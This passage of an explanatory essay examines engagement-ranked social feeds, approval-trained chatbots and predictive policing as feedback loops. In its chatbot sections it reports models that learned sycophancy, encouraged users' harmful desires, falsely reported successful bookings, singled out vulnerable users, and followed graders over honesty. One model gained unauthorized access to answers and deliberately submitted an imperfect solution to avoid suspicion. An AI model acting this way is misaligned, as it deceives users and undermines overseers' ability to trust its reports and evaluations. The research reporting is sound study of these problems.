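A feed may contain many angry posts because the algorithm promotes them or because the user follows angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) separated these two explanations on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the same user followed. The participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

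This table shows how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from those in the chronological feed. Differences are in standard deviations of the chronological tweets' ratings. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
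| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological selection. Both selections were for the same users, so their choice of accounts can't explain the difference.

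The last two rows concern the gap between revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour such as clicking or lingering, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, because survey answers can be careless or self-flattering. Twitter's algorithm was a success by that standard, as the company's own experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the platform. But judged by what users said they wanted, it was barely better than a chronological list overall and worse for political tweets.

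Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. Each user rated roughly 20 tweets, and the ranking kept the ten that the user most wanted. These expressed less anger and hostility overall, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and users saw fewer tweets from political opponents. Stated preference is therefore also an imperfect measure, at least for anyone who wants a less hostile public debate. A variant that used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets avoided most of this problem. All of these rankings drew on a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked.

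The audit covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It may also understate the algorithm's influence. Users find accounts to follow through the algorithm, and people write tweets to suit it, so the algorithm already affects which tweets appear in the chronological selection.

### Arguments that look like interest

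*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines why X's feed algorithm is mismatched with users' values. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American X users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed, and checked which posts the algorithm was more likely to promote.

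The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with the user's own, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. But from among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched the user's values less, and the values it promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was much greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

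Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts that users liked or reposted generally matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, probably because people often reply to object. Code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, which is close to Facebook's ratio of 30 to 1 for significant comments. A user who argues with a post may therefore be shown more posts they disagree with and reply to those too.

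This feedback loop is plausible but unproven. The researchers recorded only 961 interactions from 149 people, including about 65 replies (6.8%), and they say the explanation still needs a causal test. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a news article about the study, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That is too sweeping, because likes and reposts went mainly to posts that matched users' values.

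Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people set the values that they wanted their feeds to emphasize. They compared the resulting order with X's own using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.06 across 188 feeds, meaning that the two rankings agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This shows that what a feed is ranked by greatly affects what people see, but not that they would be happier with the alternative.

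### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether weeks of exposure to a ranked feed change what people think, which none of the studies above did. The experiment ran for seven weeks in the summer of 2023 with 4,965 American users. X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic one. The researchers paid each participant to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, so some people switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

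The table compares those who switched with those who had started on the same feed and kept it. The figures are in percentage points.

| Attitude | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |

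Only the changes in the first column are statistically significant. A shortage of participants does not explain the lack of significance in the second column, because about 3,760 people had started on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

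Gauthier and colleagues found that the accounts people followed likely explain the asymmetry. Users who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so much of what it had introduced them to stayed in their feeds. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender, the recommendations changed the user's taste directly. On X, they also changed the list of accounts the user follows, which persists until the user edits it.

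The two groups may also have differed from the start, since their members had chosen their original feeds. Chronological users were slightly older, more educated and more active on X. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who deliberately choose a chronological feed might react differently to an algorithmic one for reasons the survey did not measure.

It is also unclear how much of the political shift comes from optimizing for engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. They were also more often conservative (17.1% against 14.6%) and much less often from news organizations (11.3% against 26.7%). Conservative posts may have been more engaging, or X may have favoured them in some other way. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's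 owner, although earlier research had found a right-wing tilt before Elon Musk bought the company. The shift to the right is a side effect of the algorithm, though people will disagree about whether it is a harm.

### The null results on Facebook and Instagram

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran larger experiments on both platforms during the 2020 US election and found no effect on political attitudes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) describes the experiment closest to the X study. That experiment covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023), some of whom had chronological feeds instead of the usual algorithmic ones for three months.

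Users given chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, while the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Polarization did not change measurably, nor did it in other experiments in the project that removed all reshared posts or cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The most recent experiment, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reduced exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70% and found no measurable effect on attitudes.

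These results are strong evidence against the idea that engagement ranking is a major, easily reversible cause of polarization. The experiments were large and changed people's feeds substantially. The researchers point out that politics and news make up only a small part of what most people see on Facebook, and that persuasion is difficult, particularly during a presidential campaign. Michael Wagner, the outside academic who monitored the project, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta's control of the agenda had limited the researchers' independence.

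The comparison also has a problem because the participants with algorithmic feeds were using an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm around the election, during the experiment, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period.

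Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the entire 24% drop, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown about 22% less than the chronological feed. This suggests that the original finding was in the right direction but too large. The correction is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. The temporary changes may also have narrowed any difference in polarization between the two groups.

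Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry they found may also help explain the Meta result. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, which had no effect on attitudes on X either. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced which pages people followed and which groups they joined, three months without it might not have undone much of that influence. Studies in which people leave a platform altogether fit this explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. In one such experiment in 2018, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized.

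But the asymmetry can explain only some of the null results. On X, switching the algorithm on changed opinions about particular issues but not polarization, so that result gives no reason to think Facebook's algorithm had increased polarization. Nobody has tested the effect of switching the algorithm on at Facebook, whose feeds depend more on friends and family than X's do.

Like a small trial at the call centre, neither experiment could detect a feedback loop that depends on nearly everyone using the algorithm, such as the one the Polish party described. If one user switches to a chronological feed, the party's posts are still 80% negative, because the party writes them for all the users whose feeds are still ranked by engagement.

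### Re-ranking feeds to reduce hostility

A chronological feed is only one alternative to engagement ranking, and it shows more untrustworthy content. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tests the hypothesis that feeds polarize people by showing them polarizing posts, however the posts are sorted. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility further down people's feeds on X. After ten days, the gap between participants' feelings towards their own party and the other one had narrowed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

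In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X. They chose three ranking algorithms through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' normal ranking for six months around the 2024 US election. A negative number in the table means less polarization.

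| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and lowers insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
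| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats should find valuable | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserts news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because participants became cooler towards their own side. The effect is small, but Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. The statistical evidence is also modest. The researchers had planned to test ten outcomes, and the effect on polarization was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. The finding is more credible because Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect in a different sample.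 The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

With the re-ranked feeds, participants spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Outsiders increased time on X by re-ranking posts for a different purpose, so X's own algorithm was not the best possible one for keeping people on the site. A less polarizing feed may not reduce viewing time on X, though it would reduce it slightly on Facebook.

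Participants also reported worse experiences on the platforms. An index based on four survey questions fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News was also one of the two rankers that clearly reduced polarization, making people less hostile to the other party. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and posts that contradict one's assumptions are unpleasant to read, and that the inserted posts may have displaced ones that users valued. The ranker that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarization about as much as Add News, with no significant decline in reported experience.

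Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. Their extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media, and it changed too few feeds to give politicians or publishers a reason to write differently. A change for all users would give them one, as Facebook's 2018 change did. An experiment on scattered individuals cannot show whether politicians and publishers would respond with more constructive posts or just learn to write posts that a program classifies as compassionate and well reasoned.

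## Chatbots trained on user approval

Training a chatbot to win users' approval directly changes what it writes, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that people have already written. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users had liked when they tried it before the general release. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

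### From ratings to a training signal

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that first learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and finally on ratings. The last stage typically has four steps:

1. People rate answers, or say which of two they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict those ratings, because people could never rate all the answers that training requires.
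3. The chatbot answers many questions, and the reward model scores each answer.
4. The computer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then returns to step 3.

The goal is an answer that helps the user, and the measure is the predicted rating. The two can differ because the reward model mispredicts some ratings, or because people approve of a bad answer. Combining several reward models can reduce prediction errors, but even a reward model that predicted approval perfectly would give high ratings to the bad answers people approve of.

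People may like a bad answer because they can't check it, or because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts warrant. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving the responses.

Developers have usually trained chatbots on the judgments of paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why companies are also interested in ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up. These ratings are free, reflect what keeps customers happy, and allow a company to adapt a chatbot to each person. But they also give a model more to exploit during training, because a user's own messages can reveal opinions, moods and weaknesses, whereas a model normally has no information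 about the paid rater who will judge its answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, alongside signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

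An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. Training favours the flattering answer once user ratings make up more than a third of the total, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

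OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Results were generally good in offline tests, which run a model on stored questions, and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it mostly measured the same kind of approval that the update had added to the training. A more flattering model would probably do well on it.

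OpenAI also has experienced staff who try out each model by hand. Some said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. The company weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and released the update. It later described this as "the wrong call."

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

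The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and said in its first statement that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The two statements are good evidence that a model can pass its developer's tests and please its users while getting worse by the developer's own standards. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish the weights of the reward signals or a measurement of how much more flattering the model had become. Several things also changed at once, so the thumbs ratings may not have been the main cause. The update was counterproductive compared with the previous version of GPT-4o, a milder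 version of the same algorithm, but this doesn't show that users would have been better off with no chatbot.

### Training on simulated users

Some months earlier, Williams and colleagues had tested what such training might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. It held conversations with simulated users, whose replies and ratings came from other language models. The researchers trained it directly on these ratings, without a separate reward model, to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up and less of what earned a thumbs-down. They then repeated the cycle with the new version.

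They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful choice, such as trying smoking | The user making that choice and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
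| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme as training went on. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family developed it too.

In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded encouragement. This was unrealistic, so in a later version most users rewarded sound advice and only a few rewarded encouragement. Even when those few made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions, encourage their harmful desires, and give everyone else appropriate advice. Maximizing the average rating requires this, because tailoring answers to each user raises ratings from the 2% without lowering those from the other 98%.

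Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations would include two with vulnerable users on average, and would have a 13% chance of including none. The model trained with this share of vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first mixed ordinary safety training into each cycle. Even when this made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the model was getting safer.

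The researchers then had another language model remove conversations that it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped falsely reporting success but steered users away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was another imperfect measure, so training reinforced behaviour that passed the filter and still earned good ratings.

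The simulation shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so. The researchers wrote the scenarios and designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable, and they concede that their setup for advice on harmful choices was unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to produce this effect. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who ran an experiment with real people in which training on human ratings led models to mislead raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

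### How people respond to flattering answers

Experiments with real users have since tested whether people prefer flattery and whether it affects their behavior. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

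Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in total. Participants either imagined themselves in one of the forum's conflicts and read a single reply, or discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table compares those who received a sycophantic response with those who received a critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologize or make amends |
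|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants rated the sycophantic responses 9–15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments they also trusted the AI 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label reduced the effect on their judgement. Warning labels did not reduce the influence of sycophantic AI either, according to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026).

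These figures are hard to interpret because the experiment can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. In the live chat, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Nobody knew who had really been at fault either, so some of the people who came away from the chat feeling justified may have been right.

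Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that set out several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured other outcomes, but the result suggests that criticism may account for part of the difference they found.

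People do seem to mark down a franker chatbot. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one OpenAI model: the default, one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two told to be more or less sycophantic. In a benchmark where a simulated user keeps pressing for a wrong answer, the versions ended up with these shares of correct answers:

| Version | Correct after repeated pressure |
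|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% |
| Default | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% |

All four scored 53–54% on ordinary test questions without such pressure, so the instructions had changed how easily the model gave in but not its general knowledge.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the default. Another 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails, and the version they used made no detectable difference to the quality of the final draft. The researchers can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or the way the model did it, and they did not measure accuracy in the rated conversations.

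### Evidence that flattering advice can still help

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared decisions made with and without AI advice. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing, forecasting and sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided without advice, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic.

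The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet its advice moved the decisions of participants who started on opposite sides closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that these decisions would move further apart, as they should if such advice entrenches people's views. On tasks with a correct answer, the advice also made participants more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

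The proposed explanation is that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. The more sycophantic chatbot did less to bring people's views together, which fits this explanation if participants had not expected so much flattery. Still, their views ended up no further apart than those of people who received no advice.

This doesn't contradict the experiments on personal conflicts, because people have less pride at stake when deciding how to invest than when deciding whether to apologize to a friend. But it is evidence against the idea that a sycophantic chatbot generally leaves people worse off than no chatbot.

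Conlon and Schwardmann also reported that participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Together with Naveed and Fain's results, this suggests that approval rises as a chatbot becomes more agreeable, then levels off or falls. Training on average approval would then settle at the amount of flattery that people like best, and today's models may already be close to it. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' opening messages to 102 other models, they found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

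That limit is only partly reassuring. The most popular level of flattery can still be too high, as the default model's 60% accuracy under pressure suggests. An average also obscures the fact that some people want much more flattery than others, and the 2% in the simulated therapy conversations show how training could teach a model to treat them differently. The update that OpenAI withdrew was more flattering than the version it replaced, and the users who tested it still liked it.

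### Weeks of flattering advice

In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the feedback loop forms because each version of the model is trained on ratings of the previous one. A loop can also form without retraining if the model's answers change the person using it.

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such changes over three weeks. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no record of earlier conversations. They became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group.

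The sycophantic group's satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the sycophantic group spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In support of this, the group's satisfaction was lower mainly when the chatbot made participants feel almost as understood as friends and family did.

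If people who feel understood by a chatbot bring it more of their problems, they will receive more affirmation, and friends may seem even less satisfying. The experiment supports parts of this loop but could not show all of it, because the researchers fixed how often people used the chatbot. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

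Memory could add another feedback loop, since a chatbot that stores a user's opinions can tailor later answers to them. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

### What ratings are good for

User ratings are still useful. OpenAI defends thumbs ratings by arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user whose code won't run, or whose question the chatbot ignored, knows about a problem that reward models may not have detected. After the failed update, the company said it had misread user feedback and needed to interpret it better and weigh it against other evidence.

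The experiments suggest that defence is strongest when users can soon check an answer and bear its consequences themselves. Ratings are much less informative when an error is hidden, as in the failed booking, when the harm comes later, as with encouragement to use drugs, or when the harm falls on someone else, such as the friend who never gets an apology. Users rate an answer before any of these consequences occur, so collecting more ratings would not fix the problem.

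Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will correct their chatbots' flattery unprompted, because it brings users back, and they call for outside audits before release. The finding that extra flattery lowers demand weakens their argument about incentives but does not refute it, since demand might also fall if a company made its chatbot much franker.

### Models that work for the grader

By 2026, researchers were also studying a broader version of the problem. Much of recent models' training relies on automatic graders, such as programs that check whether code passes its tests. A model trained this way may learn to do what developers intend, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Developers can't tell the two apart as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

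Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and the developer's leadership opposes it. In the other's, the roles are reversed. If R is how often a copy shows the behaviour, then

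gap = R(grader for, leadership against) − R(grader against, leadership for)

A large positive gap means the model's behaviour follows the grader's preference. The documents must give the two parties conflicting preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models assumed the others shared it.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

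| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, so its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. In tests of harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, the gap also grew during training. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the late version was simply better at absorbing documents.

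The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the versions of o3 were not the ones the public used. But Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of the same tendency in models released in 2026. Many of these signs were reported in system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models. Early in its training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote out guesses about what a grader would check and tailored its work to them. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was attending to grading, even though neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious".

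A model that follows its grader this closely should also do well on safety tests, since those have graders too. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in a prompt, some models recognized the exercise as a test and therefore sided with users or developers. Planting the information through training avoided this, but the researchers are not sure it will keep working on models that can notice what was planted.

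## Police patrols directed by crime prediction

A program that decides where police patrol also affects where they find crime, and the crimes they find become data for its next predictions. Offences that nobody reports and no officer sees never enter the records, so a district that officers rarely visit can look safe even if it has a lot of crime.

Place-based predictive policing uses records of past crimes to choose the streets that officers patrol on their next shift. Police have long known that crime clusters in a few places, and many forces map these "hot spots" from recent incidents. Prediction software identifies them with a statistical model that it updates every day. The best-known product is PredPol, which its makers renamed Geolitica in 2021. The goal is to reduce crime and, for many people, to treat the neighbourhoods involved fairly, but the measure is how many recorded incidents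 fall where the program predicted them.

### From past records to the next patrol

PredPol divides a city into squares of about 150 metres and treats crimes like earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the expected rate of crime in a square at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

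The sum runs over the square's past crimes, which happened at times tᵢ. Here μ is the square's long-run background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. In their version, the software estimated these numbers from the past year's records and put the 20 squares with the highest rates on the officers' maps.

The formula doesn't use race or income, a fact PredPol has cited in its defence. It also doesn't account for where officers have been, so it can't distinguish a square with a lot of crime from one with a lot of policing. Mohler and colleagues suggest that future models might include patrol times and locations, though their reason is that patrols appeared to deter crime in their trial.

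How much this matters depends on how incidents enter the records. Residents report some, such as burglaries, regardless of where police patrol, while officers discover others, such as drug possession, mostly in the places they patrol.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) isolates the loop with a model of one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds an incident there, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

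Suppose first that the districts have equal crime rates. The share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a random level, with probabilities that depend only on the starting balls in the urn. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 30 red balls and 10 black ones, A ends up with 75% of patrols on average, so an old imbalance in the records tends to persist even though the districts are identical. More data doesn't correct it, because the officer collects the data in the same proportions.

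Now let 100 visits to A turn up 10 incidents on average, and 100 visits to B turn up 9. If A's current share of the balls is x, the chance that the next new ball is red is

10x / (10x + 9(1 − x))

The chance that the next recorded incident is in district A is always larger than A's current share, x, as long as both colours remain in the urn. When A's share is 50%, the chance is 52.6%, and when it is 90%, the chance is 90.9%. Each new incident therefore tends to raise A's share, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100%. In their own example, the districts have crime rates of 10% and 11%, and the district with the 11% rate eventually gets every patrol.

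The theorem describes the long run, and the shift toward A can be very slow. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and chance variation is ignored, A's share reaches only about 65% after 9,000 recorded incidents, and 90% after almost 40 billion. Discarding old records, as PredPol does, makes the shift much faster. If each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing each day, A's share rises from 50% to 90% in about six years. When incidents are few, the last ball of one colour may also disappear by chance, and the officer then never returns to that district, even if it has more crime.

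Ensign and colleagues simulated this version of the urn with figures for two areas of Oakland, California. The first had an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day and the second 2.82, so a proportional split would give the first 56.7% of patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days, the first area was getting nearly all the patrols.

Whether sending every patrol to district A is counter-productive depends on the goal. If the goal is to find the most incidents, this allocation is the best one, because an officer who always patrols A finds 10 incidents per 100 visits, compared with about 9.5 under a proportional split. Ensign and colleagues define effective policing as giving each district a share of patrols equal to its share of crime. By that standard, the allocation is counter-productive, because a small difference in crime leaves B with no police protection and A's residents with all the encounters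 with police.

### Correcting the records

The proposed remedy is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover. In the urn model, where each colour stands for a district, a discovered incident adds a ball of its district's colour only if a second ball drawn from the urn has the other colour. The more often officers visit a district, the larger the share of incidents discovered there that is discarded.

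If A gets 900 of every 1,000 patrols, officers find 90 incidents there and 9 in B, a ratio of 10 to 1. The correction keeps 10% of A's incidents and 90% of B's, which leaves 9 and 8.1 on average, a ratio of 10 to 9. Any other split of patrols gives the same corrected ratio, so the urn moves towards 10 to 9 and gives A 52.6% of patrols in the long run. A less wasteful method keeps every incident and divides each count by the share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 9/0.1 = 90 for B. Statisticians use the same weighting in surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others.

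Incidents that residents report weaken the loop even without a correction, since reports come from both districts every day. Let w be the weight that the model gives to discovered incidents, with 1 − w for reported ones, and let a and b be the two crime rates. A's long-run share x is then the solution between 0 and 1 of

w(a − b)x² + [(1 − w)(a + b) − w(a − b)]x − (1 − w)a = 0

For w below 1, this gives the shares in the table. The last row is the case with no reports.

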